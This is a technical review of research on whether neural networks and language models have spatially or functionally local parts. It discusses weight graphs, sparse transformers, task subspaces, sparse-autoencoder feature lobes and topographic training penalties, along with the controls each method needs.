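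The resulting groups of skills did not match standard cognitive categories such as memory or language. Communities of modules differed in their mix of skills, but fine-tuning the community associated with a skill did not clearly improve accuracy over fine-tuning the same number of randomly chosen modules. Fine-tuning all the modules worked best.

These results are evidence against a simple map from modules to human cognitive skills. They provide little evidence about weight-graph distance, because the links come from pruning results and skill labels, not from the weights between neurons. The analysis could also easily miss specialised neurons, because its units are coarse (one matrix can contain thousands of neurons with different functions) and most question sets need several skills at once.

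### Why transformers are harder

In a plain network, a single weight connects two neurons. In a transformer, neurons in different layers connect only through the residual stream, so a graph of the raw weights would link neurons to the stream's dimensions. Rotating the stream can change all of those links without changing the function the network computes.

One can avoid this by comparing the direction a neuron writes to with the direction a later neuron reads from. If $w$ and $r$ are these directions and $G$ is a rotation, then $(wG)\cdot(rG) = w \cdot r$, so rotating the coordinates doesn't change the result. But this comparison can link a neuron to any neuron in any later layer, which gives 623 million possible pairs in GPT-2 small.

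Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, computed these links for seven models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. For a component that writes through the matrix $W$ and another that reads through $R$, the strength of the link is

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For two neurons, this is the absolute cosine of the angle between the write and read directions. A neuron that writes along (1, 0) and one that reads along (0.6, 0.8) have a link of 0.6. Dividing by the norms removes the effect of rescaling. With random directions in a stream of $d$ dimensions, the average of $C^2$ is $1/d$, which makes a typical link in GPT-2 small about 0.04.

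Among GPT-2 small's neurons, 140,927 pairs had a link of at least 0.2, whereas chance would give 14. Only 2,066 pairs, or about one in 300,000, reached 0.5. On ordinary text, the activations of these strongly linked pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This shows that the links have an effect, but a neuron that reads another's output should correlate with it even if the two do different jobs, such as successive steps of a computation.

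The attention heads give a better test. Wang kept the 1,051 strongest links among GPT-2 small's 144 heads, comparing each link with others of the same type between heads the same number of layers apart, and found five communities. Each community spanned at least eight of the 12 layers, so closeness in this graph differs greatly from closeness in depth. One community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads.

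Freezing the output of that community at its average removed 94.7 percent of the model's ability to copy repeated random text. Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9 percent. Some of this effect was certain in advance because the community includes the five induction heads, which alone accounted for 60.8 percent. The rest of the effect suggests that weights can be used to identify backups and supporting heads that are hard to find one at a time. A stricter comparison would freeze the five induction heads together with 25 random ones. Wang tested only copying, so it is unknown whether the other four communities have functions of their own.

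Neurons can also share a function without being linked to each other. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* groups neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for the same predictions, without using the weights between them. One group has six neurons in six layers, which promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing all six changed the predictions greatly, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. Removing almost everything else in those six feed-forward layers instead gave a divergence of only 0.053.

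Removing any one of the six had almost no effect. They seem to promote the same words in parallel, which doesn't require them to receive each other's output. A graph that links neurons by which ones receive another's output could therefore miss such a group entirely. Groups of this kind explained at least one layer's contribution for 10.3 percent of new prompts, so this method leaves most of the model's behaviour unexplained too.

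Some language models may develop clearer groups in their weight graphs because of their design. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) reports that training produces a graph with positive modularity in the weight matrices of its own architecture. But positive modularity means only that more links fall inside groups than expected by chance, and Béna and Goodman found little specialisation in networks with much higher modularity.

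### Training with few weights

Another approach is to train a transformer with few enough connections to follow individually. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this with models of Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

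Sparsity also gives the residual stream meaningful axes. Rotating the stream would turn most of the zeros into small nonzero weights, which the training rule forbids. The order of the dimensions and neurons is still arbitrary, because reordering a matrix's rows or columns doesn't change how many zeros it has.

For each of 20 simple tasks, the team searched for the smallest set of parts that could perform the task while everything else was fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. If size means the number of connections, part of that difference arises because nearly every weight in an ordinary model is nonzero. Removing a circuit's parts from an otherwise intact model severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

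One circuit closes a quoted string with the matching quotation mark. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal. The complete circuit has 12 nodes (neurons, attention channels, and points where a part of the network reads from or writes to the residual stream) and nine connections.

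Even in this sparse model, connected neurons don't all belong to the same task. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. The others may serve related functions in other text, but Gao and colleagues started from tasks and looked for their connections. The direct test of weight-graph distance would be to cluster the weight graph first and then examine what the clusters do, which they did not do. Sparse models would be well suited to this test because each neuron has so few connections.

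Gao and colleagues describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists both problems. Gao and colleagues also have preliminary results from training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned maps between their activity, so that the sparse model can help explain the ordinary one.

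## Activation-space distance: directions and features in place of neurons

A task can have its own direction in a layer's activity without having its own neurons. Suppose task A depends on the number $s$, task B depends on the number $t$, and a layer's two units hold $s+t$ and $s-t$. Removing either unit harms both tasks, so removing single neurons reveals no specialisation. But the sum of the two units is $2s$ and their difference is $2t$, so the direction (1, 1) serves only task A and the direction (1, −1) serves only task B. A null result for neurons, or for clusters of neurons in the weight graph, may therefore mean only that the experimenter tested the wrong components.

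The usual measure of activation-space distance is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which stays the same under reordering and under rotation of the residual stream.

### Searching for separate subspaces

Saha and colleagues, who found that specialised units in tanh networks were no guide to what each task needs, also looked for directions. They multiplied a layer's activity $h$ by a matrix $Q$ and split the result into three blocks:

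$$Qh = (z_A,\ z_B,\ z_{\text{rest}})$$

The first block is meant for task A, the second for task B, and the third for everything else. The experiments used three families of matrices. In the narrowest, $Q$ only reorders the units, so each task gets its own units. In the next, $Q$ can be any rotation, so each task gets its own perpendicular directions. In the widest, $Q$ can be any invertible matrix with a limited condition number (the ratio of its greatest stretch to its smallest), and the directions need not be perpendicular. Apart from reflections, each family contains the one before it.

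For recurrent networks with 256 units, they trained $Q$ together with two linear readouts, one producing task A's answers from $z_A$ and the other producing task B's from $z_B$. To test the result, they ran the network on new trials and, at every time step, set one block to zero, converted the activity back with $Q^{-1}$ and let the network continue. Their double dissociation index is

$$\max\big(\min(s_A, s_B) - \max(c_A, c_B),\ 0\big)$$

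where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the intended losses of accuracy and $c_A$ and $c_B$ the losses on the other task. If the intended losses are 0.6 and 0.5 and the unintended ones 0.1 and 0.05, the index is 0.4. The table gives the results for the two dissimilar tasks on which they had also tested single units.

| What the experimenters removed | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Units, assigned by their activity | 0.59 | 0.00 |
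| Units, best reordering found | 0.59–0.73 | 0.08 |
| Directions found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions found by a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh networks have separable parts, but almost none of the separation lines up with individual units. In the softplus networks, using directions instead of units improves the separation only a little. The linear map scored slightly lower than the rotation in these networks, even though every rotation is a linear map, so the search doesn't always find the best split.

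In a second experiment, tanh networks judged either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a cue. The index was near zero for units and rotations, and 0.28 for linear maps with 15 directions per task. Removing the motion directions lowered accuracy on motion from 87 to 51 percent, about chance, while accuracy on colour fell only to 84 percent.

Linear maps can succeed where rotations fail because two tasks may use directions that aren't perpendicular. Suppose task A uses (1, 0) and task B uses (0.8, 0.6). Deleting everything along (1, 0) shortens task B's signal from 1 to 0.6. A linear map can instead write the activity as a multiple of A's direction plus a multiple of B's, and delete only A's term.

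Results from the same networks give reason for caution about directions found by prediction alone. The single direction that best predicted motion explained 77 percent of its variance, and the one for colour explained 76 percent, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percent.

### Retrieval in vision and language models

Saha and colleagues trained $Q$ on pairs of inputs, for both image classifiers and language models. For image classifiers, some pairs showed the same scene in two artistic styles, and others showed two scenes in the same style. Training brought same-scene images closer together in a content block and same-style images closer together in a style block. For language models, the inputs in each pair shared either meaning or grammatical structure.

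They tested these blocks by retrieval. Each test image had 99 others with the same style, and they counted how many of these were among its 99 nearest neighbours in each block. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, the style block found 1.1 times as many as the content block after reordering, 7.2 times after rotation and 16.1 times after a linear map. For images with the same content, the content block found 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3 times as many as the style block. In the ResNet family, all three methods separated style from content only weakly. In GPT-2 XL, rotations and linear maps clearly separated grammar from meaning, but reordering hardly did.

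Retrieval shows that the two kinds of information can be separated, but not that the model uses them separately. Saha and colleagues did not remove the content directions to test whether the classifier would stop recognising objects while still distinguishing textures, though they describe this as a natural next step. Their causal evidence comes only from the recurrent networks.

Individual neurons can also be useful units of analysis in language models. Han and colleagues found different sets of important neurons for language and for reasoning, and examined what the models wrote after ablation. When the top language neurons were removed, the models made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned as before, whereas removing the top neurons for physical reasoning led them to write well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions.

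### Whether the search created the split

A flexible enough search might find a split in any network. Saha and colleagues tested this on the motion and colour networks, where the learned maps scored 0.261 on average, while random maps with exactly the same stretches scored 0.0009 and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. As expected, the best linear map never scored above 0.06 when one task was a version of the other with an added delay, or shared its core computation. In the vision models, retrieval was close to chance when the labels were shuffled.

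These controls make it unlikely that flexibility alone produced the dissociations, but selection could still have inflated the scores. The team estimated how well the map separated the tasks every 100 rounds of training and kept the best version. The linear scores of 0.47 and 0.70 are also the highest across all the subspace sizes and condition-number limits they tried. Scores for the overlapping tasks were selected in the same way and stayed near zero, so selection can't explain most of the effect. Choosing the settings on some trained networks and reporting the scores on others would remove the remaining doubt.

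A split is also specific to the two tasks that guided the search. The directions that separate task A from task B may differ from those that separate A from C, so the method doesn't give a fixed list of parts to measure distances between.

### Sparse autoencoders and lobes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does produce a list, and without being told about any task. It is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

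$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how strongly the feature fires on the current token, and $b$ is a constant. Almost all the $f_i$ are zero for any one token. Features tend to be easier to interpret than neurons. The order of features in the dictionary is arbitrary, but their directions can be compared.

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, a study first released in 2024, asked whether features that fire in the same documents also point in similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b and recorded which of about 16,000 features at layer 12 fired in each block of 256 tokens. They compared several measures of joint firing, and the phi coefficient matched the directions best:

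$$\phi = \frac{p_{12} - p_1 p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of blocks in which each feature fires, and $p_{12}$ is the share in which both do. If two features each fire in 20 of 100 blocks and share 15, $\phi$ is 0.69. If they share 4, as expected by chance, it is 0.

Spectral clustering on these coefficients divided the features into groups that Li and colleagues call lobes. With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split roughly into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers.

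They then clustered the same features by the cosines between their directions and compared the two clusterings. Adjusted mutual information, which measures how much one set of labels reveals about another beyond chance, was 954 standard deviations above its value for shuffled labels. A classifier that predicted a feature's lobe from its direction beat one given random directions by 74 standard deviations. These results show that the agreement isn't due to chance, but they don't measure its strength, because with 16,000 features even a weak relationship would be many standard deviations from chance.

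Later work finds the geometry less tidy at a finer scale. According to *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), features in language models are much closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be, but few are nearly parallel to them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes concepts such as days of the week as curved surfaces in the activity of Llama-3.1-8B, with each feature covering a patch. Two features for different days are part of the same concept, but may point in different directions and rarely fire at once.

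Bhalla and colleagues took three features each for colours, days and temperature, and tried to recover the three groups. Cosines between the features' directions failed, but the groups could be recovered from the probability that one feature fires given that another does. They could also be recovered with an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of features is linked, positively or negatively, after accounting for all the others. The test is small, with nine features, and it doesn't contradict the lobes, which are far coarser. It does mean that the angles between features are not a reliable way to identify the members of a small functional group.

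### How much of the agreement is built in

The lobe study compares features' directions with their joint firing, and both are derived from the same activity. A feature fires when the activity extends far enough along the direction that the SAE uses to detect it. This direction often resembles $d_i$. If two features' directions have a cosine of 0.6, activity of size 10 along the first has a component of 6 along the second, and may set off both features. Some agreement between direction and joint firing would therefore follow from how SAEs work.

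SAE training can also shift directions towards each other. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained a one-feature SAE on data with two perpendicular features, the second appearing only with the first. The SAE mixed some of the second feature into its single direction because this lowered the reconstruction error. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2b, the effect was worst in small dictionaries, but it was still present with 65,536 features.

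This kind of hedging could create neighbours. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be perpendicular features of equal length that often occur together, and suppose the SAE has no latent for $c$ and instead learns the directions $a + 0.25c$ and $b + 0.25c$. Their cosine similarity is 0.0625/1.0625, or about 0.06. In a stream with 2,304 dimensions, like Gemma-2-2b's, that is nearly three standard deviations above the average for random directions, and the effects of several missing features would add up.

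The random directions in the lobe study don't rule this out, because Li and colleagues replaced the directions but kept the original SAE's lobes, which breaks any built-in link between where a feature points and when it fires. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, provide a better control by fixing an SAE's directions at random values and training only the rest. Any relation between angle and joint firing in such an SAE can't come from learned directions, so it estimates the built-in part. Hedging can't occur with fixed directions, however, so one should also check whether the agreement weakens as the dictionary grows. The same study found that SAEs with partly random components scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), so interpretable features don't prove that the directions are right.

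Even genuine closeness between features may reflect the text more than any division of labour in the network. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a network to compress a record of which of 10,000 words occur in a passage, and then reconstruct it. When the compressed version had only 200 numbers, words with related meanings formed clusters. Giving "December" and "Christmas" similar directions helps the network reconstruct the record, since one word predicts the other. With 800 numbers the clusters weakened, but they returned when training penalised large weights. The network had only one task, so the clusters could not reflect separate functions. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) likewise traces geometric patterns in word embeddings and transformers to which words occur together.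 Repeating the lobe analysis within one type of document, such as code, would show how much of the structure depends on topic.

### Removing a direction

Interventions best answer the charge of circularity, provided they measure something other than the geometry. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) removed features from the output of a feed-forward layer in Pythia-160M and measured how features in the residual stream just after it changed. They tested 262,735 combinations of a feature already in the stream, a feature that the layer adds and a target feature. Removing the added feature strongly affected the target in 14.5 percent of all combinations, and in 70.2 percent of those where the added feature and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7. But in 88 percent of the strong cases, neither the existing feature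 nor the added one had a cosine that high with the target. In a partial check on Gemma-3-4B, this was true of 54 percent of the strong cases.

High cosines succeed here almost as a matter of arithmetic, because subtracting a vector from the stream lowers the value read along any direction close to it. Predicting effects on the model's output is harder, because similar directions don't guarantee similar effects. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), removing a feature from Gemma-2-2B always changed the activity along the same line, but the change in the output scores usually varied with the context.

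Groups of features can still matter for a task. Hoang and colleagues selected nine features that were active on nearly all examples of a simple labelling task, and removing them together lowered accuracy from 100 to 18 percent. Removing nine others that fired about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 94 percent on average. They chose these features by when they fired, not by their directions. Removing groups of features with neighbouring directions, and testing on several tasks, would show whether neighbours are needed for the same tasks.

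Such a group has no location that one could cut out, because a typical direction involves most of the layer's units. Each unit contributes to thousands of directions, so deleting units damages them all. Deleting a direction instead shrinks the features near it. A feature at a cosine of 0.6 to the deleted direction keeps only 80 percent of its length. Each of the two lobes in Gemma-2-2b has roughly 8,000 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, so either lobe almost certainly spans the whole space, and deleting everything along its directions would erase the other lobe too. One can switch off a lobe only by subtracting the SAE's estimate of its features' contributions at each token.

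## Networks trained to have a spatial layout

Researchers can train a network so that the locations of its units are meaningful. Most of these topographic networks are models of the brain, but they are also useful positive controls for tests of neighbourhood. If a test finds no link between distance and function in a network trained to have one, its negative results for standard networks are weak evidence.

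### How a penalty creates neighbours

The designer first assigns each unit fixed coordinates on a two-dimensional sheet. Training then minimises the usual task loss plus a spatial penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{spatial}}$$

Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, use a penalty on activity. For pairs of units in the same region of the sheet, let $r$ be the list of correlations between their activities over a batch of text, and $d$ the list of inverse distances between them. The penalty is

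$$L_{\text{spatial}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \mathrm{corr}(r, d)\big)$$

It is 0 if correlation rises exactly in line with inverse distance, 0.5 if the two are unrelated, and 1 if they are perfectly opposed.

Suppose that in the layer with three edge units (E) and three colour units (C), units of the same type have a correlation of 0.8 and units of different types have a correlation of 0.1. If the units are placed in a row, the penalty is 0.17 for the order E E E C C C and 0.71 for E C E C E C. The task loss is the same for both orders, but with TopoLM's setting of $\alpha = 2.5$ the total loss is about 1.4 higher for the second.

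Other designs penalise differences in weights. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, sum $\|w_i - w_j\|^2$ over pairs of adjacent units. For units A, B and C with incoming weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), the order A, B, C gives a penalty of 2 + 5 = 7, while C, A, B gives 1 + 2 = 3.

The penalty therefore breaks the permutation symmetry of training but not that of the output. Reordering the starting weights no longer produces a reordered copy of the same trained network, so similarity can depend on position. Some symmetry remains, because B, A, C, the mirror image of C, A, B, also has a penalty of 3. On a square sheet, the four rotations and their mirror images all preserve the distances, so a patch of face units could form in any corner. A test should therefore compare distances between units,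 not coordinates, across training runs.

### TDANN, TopoLM and Topoformer

The topographic deep artificial neural network (TDANN) is an image model that Eshed Margalit and colleagues described in its current form in 2024. Truong and Hasson (2025) explain in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs Through Weight Similarity* that TDANN's designers first place units according to how similar their activity is in an already trained network, then train with those positions fixed. This sorting makes neighbours alike before the penalty has any effect, so a fair control needs the same sorting.

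The usual statistic for TDANN is smoothness, the difference between the highest and lowest values on a plot of correlation against distance. Because smoothness can't be negative, noise alone gives a positive score, so the score has to be compared with a shuffled baseline. Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, compared TDANN with their own network, which has a similar degree of layout. Performance fell by 6 percent for TDANN and 3 percent for theirs, relative to versions without a layout.

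TopoLM is a small GPT-2-style model with 784 units in each attention and feed-forward output, arranged on a 28 × 28 grid. Rathi and colleagues shuffled the units' positions separately for each layer because otherwise the model could lower the penalty by passing the same spatial pattern from layer to layer.

They measured the layout with Moran's $I$. If $x_i$ is a unit's preference for verbs over nouns, $\bar{x}$ is the average preference of the $N$ units, and $w_{ij}$ is 1 for adjacent units and 0 for others, then

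$$I = \frac{N}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_j-\bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

With E as 1 and C as −1, the row E E E C C C scores 0.6 and the row E C E C E C scores −1. A random arrangement on a large grid scores about 0.

| Measure | TopoLM | Same model without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Moran's $I$, verbs against nouns | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Moran's $I$ after blurring | 0.81 | 0.60 |
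| Loss on new text | 3.075 | 2.966 |
| BLiMP (grammar) | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| GLUE (language tasks) | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The difference in loss means TopoLM's perplexity is about 12 percent higher. Rathi and colleagues suggest that its GLUE score may be better because the penalty reduces overfitting.

Rathi and colleagues blurred the activity to imitate a brain scanner, which averages over many neighbouring cells. Blurring alone raised the control's score from 0.11 to 0.60 (second row of the table), so blurring only the topographic model would greatly overstate how spatially organised it is.

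The control's value of 0.11 is also puzzling. Randomly shuffling units on a 28 × 28 grid would give values with a standard deviation of only about 0.02, and nothing in the control's training should favour any particular arrangement of units. Shuffling the control's units and repeating the measurement would show whether the analysis itself adds some clustering.

*Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) restricts connections instead of adding a penalty. In a standard attention head, each query channel multiplies only the key channel with the same index. Topoformer inserts a fixed matrix $M$ of zeros and ones, so that the score becomes $QMK^\top$ and each key channel multiplies the sum of a small pool of neighbouring query channels. Reordering the query and key channels together doesn't change the scores in a standard head, but in Topoformer it would give each key channel a different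 pool. The output matrix also connects each unit only to nearby ones.

The team trained a 16-layer BERT this way, with one head per layer so that the layout would not be split between heads. Their statistic for how much correlation falls with distance was positive in every layer, highest for queries and keys and lowest for values. On GLUE, Topoformer scored 75.3, compared with 76.9 for a standard model with one head and 78.1 for one with several. Using one head instead of several therefore lowered the score by 1.2 points, and the layout lowered it by another 1.6. Accuracy fell more in a one-layer model that classified film reviews, from 83 percent to 81 with pooled queries and to 75 with both restrictions.

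Rathi and colleagues also applied their verb and noun test to Topoformer. Moran's $I$ was 0.66, higher than TopoLM's, but only 11 percent of units significantly distinguished verbs from nouns. With another set of words, no unit did, yet Moran's $I$ was still about 0.6. If neighbouring units share noise, a map of their measured preferences will be smooth even when none of them is selective. A test should therefore check selectivity as well as smoothness.

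### Similar weights or similar activity

Truong and Hasson compared two penalties in otherwise identical image classifiers. The layer just before each network's output had 121 units on an 11 × 11 grid. One penalty was the average distance between adjacent units' incoming weights. The other was the average of $1 - r$, where $r$ is the correlation between adjacent units' activities. Neither included a term to make distant units differ. For each penalty, they trained ten networks at each of six strengths on handwritten digits, and did the same on CIFAR-10.

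In the 2025 version of the study, the weight penalty produced smooth maps, while the activity penalty produced maps that looked striped. With the activity penalty, the correlations between pairs of units peaked near 0 and near 1, meaning the penalty had made some units strongly correlated and left the rest unrelated.

*Beyond topography*, the journal version by Truong and Hasson (July 2026), revises this. Both penalties now gave smooth maps, but only the weight penalty placed units with correlated activity close together. Under the strongest activity penalty, the average distance between correlated units was almost as large as the average distance between all pairs of units in the grid.

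A larger test that shows why is Truong and Hasson's fine-tuning of a ResNet34 image classifier on 100 classes of photographs, with a 16 × 16 grid before the output. The table reports effective dimensionality, which estimates how many independent directions the activity uses. It is 1 if a single direction accounts for all the variation.

| Measure | No penalty | Activity, weaker | Activity, stronger | Weights, weaker | Weights, stronger |
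|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moran's $I$ | about 0 | about 0.2 | about 0.3 | about 0.40 | about 0.72 |
| Effective dimensionality | 52.9 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 38.1 | 21.2 |
| The same, with each image's activity scaled to equal length | 51.6 | 49.2 | 44.3 | 37.2 | 21.2 |
| Accuracy | 89.2% | 88.9% | 89.0% | 89.3% | 89.3% |

Under the activity penalty, nearly all the variation came from one signal shared by every unit, which was how strongly an image drove the whole grid. This made every pair of units highly correlated, whether or not they were adjacent, so almost any arrangement of the units satisfied the penalty. Information about classes survived as small differences on top of the shared signal, so accuracy hardly changed.

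This shortcut doesn't work for the weight penalty. Adding the same large vector to every unit's incoming weights can make all their activities more correlated, but it leaves the differences between their weights unchanged. Small weight differences, on the other hand, do guarantee similar responses. For an input $x$, and leaving biases aside,

$$|w_i\cdot x - w_j\cdot x| \le \|w_i - w_j\|\,\|x\|$$

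TopoLM's penalty prevents the shortcut differently, because it falls only if nearby pairs of units are more correlated than distant pairs. The choice of penalty therefore determines whether "neighbours" are units with similar inputs, units more correlated with each other than with distant units, or merely units that share a signal with the whole layer.

### What a layout adds

Some benefits that researchers attribute to a layout may come from the penalty instead. Truong and Hasson made small deliberate changes to 100 photographs to try to make the classifier change its answer. With no penalty, the answer stayed the same through every change tested for 25 percent of the photographs, compared with 50 percent under the stronger weight penalty. The figure also rose to 36 percent under the stronger activity penalty, which produced no local function, so at least part of the gain doesn't require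 a layout. But when random pixels were turned black or white, the network without a penalty performed best at four of five noise levels.

Networks trained with the weight penalty also lost less accuracy when Truong and Hasson added noise to the weights between the grid and the output. On digits, accuracy fell by up to 5 percent, compared with up to 20 percent under the activity penalty. Rescaling could explain some of this difference. Shrinking the ReLU units' incoming weights and enlarging their outgoing ones lowers the weight penalty, and noise of a fixed size has less effect on larger outgoing weights, whatever the layout. Scaling the noise to the size of the outgoing weights would control for this.

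Compression depends more directly on position. Deb and colleagues trained language models with a penalty for differences between the sheet of weights and a blurred copy of it. They then shrank the topographic layers by 80 percent by downsampling the sheet, which reduced one model from 125.6 to 102.3 million parameters. Downsampling merges adjacent units, so it works only if neighbours are nearly interchangeable. Models with a strong layout lost little performance. Models without a layout lost more, as expected if their neighbours are unrelated.

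Evidence that function becomes local is less direct. Ranka and colleagues trained vision transformers on 100 classes of photographs with a weight penalty. For each of 20 classes, they found the 16 units that responded most to it. They then copied those units' activity into the network while it processed an image of another class, and measured how much the output changed. The change was 2.79 times as large as with 16 random units, compared with 1.68 times in networks trained without the penalty. Accuracy was 59.6 percent with the penalty and 61.2 percent without it.

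Ranka and colleagues call these groups topographic clusters, but they chose the units by activity, not position. On a 16 × 24 sheet, the 16 chosen units were 9.9 steps apart on average, compared with 10.6 for random units. The experiment shows that the most responsive units had more influence on the output, but it hardly tests whether neighbouring units do. Testing that would require copying the activity of a compact patch and comparing the effect with that of copying equally responsive units scattered over the sheet. The experiment also used only three training runs per setting. Treating all 60 combinations of class and run as independent gave a p-value below 0.0001, but comparing the averages of the three runs gave 0.08.

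### A layout for a larger model

In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (June 2026) gave a spatial layout to Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that processes images, sound and text. Their version, Topo-Omni, places the units of all layers on one sheet. They fine-tuned it on 4,364 videos with a penalty like TopoLM's, using captions generated by the original model as the training targets.

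Topo-Omni developed clusters for faces, scenes, voices, language and arithmetic, among others. After each layer, a learned matrix maps the residual stream onto the sheet, and its inverse maps it back. The two cancel, so the matrix can mix the stream's dimensions without changing the output. A unit on the sheet is therefore a direction in the residual stream rather than one of the original model's neurons. This design helps explain why the layout had so little effect on performance. On a test that combines images, sound and text, Topo-Omni scored 43.8 percent, compared with 43.7 percent for a version fine-tuned without the penalty.

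AlKhamissi and colleagues then suppressed the most face-selective 10 percent of units in the image encoder's face region. The model almost completely lost the ability to identify faces but still recognised most bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units for those other categories left face identification almost intact. The team notes that researchers can also find and remove selective units in models without a layout. The layout places these units close together, so researchers can target them as a patch.

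### Whether the penalty puts the clusters there

One could object that training rewarded the clusters in these networks, so finding them is not a discovery. Truong and Hasson make this point about penalties that both pull neighbouring units together and push distant ones apart. Training under such a penalty succeeds only if local clusters form, so Truong and Hasson used only adjacent pairs.

The usual reply is that the penalty doesn't specify which categories will cluster. TopoLM was trained without noun or verb labels, yet its map of verb and noun preferences scored 0.80 on Moran's $I$, a measure of spatial clustering, for concrete words and 0.23 for abstract words. The control scored 0.11 for concrete words and 0.12 for abstract words. In brain scans, responses to nouns and verbs also differ for concrete words but not for abstract ones. In a network from Deb and colleagues, the map of face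 preferences resembled the map of body preferences (similarity 0.79) but not the map of scene preferences (−0.41).

The reply is right about the categories, but these come from the task and the data. A penalty on activity places correlated units together, so if the network responds similarly to faces and bodies, the units that respond to faces will end up close to those that respond to bodies. One could measure that similarity in a standard network without a layout. The clusters are therefore evidence about which functions are related, but they aren't evidence that a network would put related functions side by side without the penalty.

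### Using the networks as a control

The objection doesn't matter for a positive control, which needs an effect that someone put there. To check a test of neighbourhood, one can run it on a topographic network and on the same design trained without the penalty:

1. Similarity should fall with distance on the sheet in the topographic network but not in the other, on inputs that played no part in training.
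2. The effect should disappear when one shuffles the units' positions, and should usually grow with the strength of the penalty.
3. Removing a compact patch should harm some tasks much more than others, and the difference should be larger than for scattered units with the same total effect on performance.

Truong and Hasson's activity-penalised ResNet34 is a useful extra check on tests for local function. Its units are highly correlated whether they are adjacent or distant, so comparing only adjacent pairs will give a false positive.
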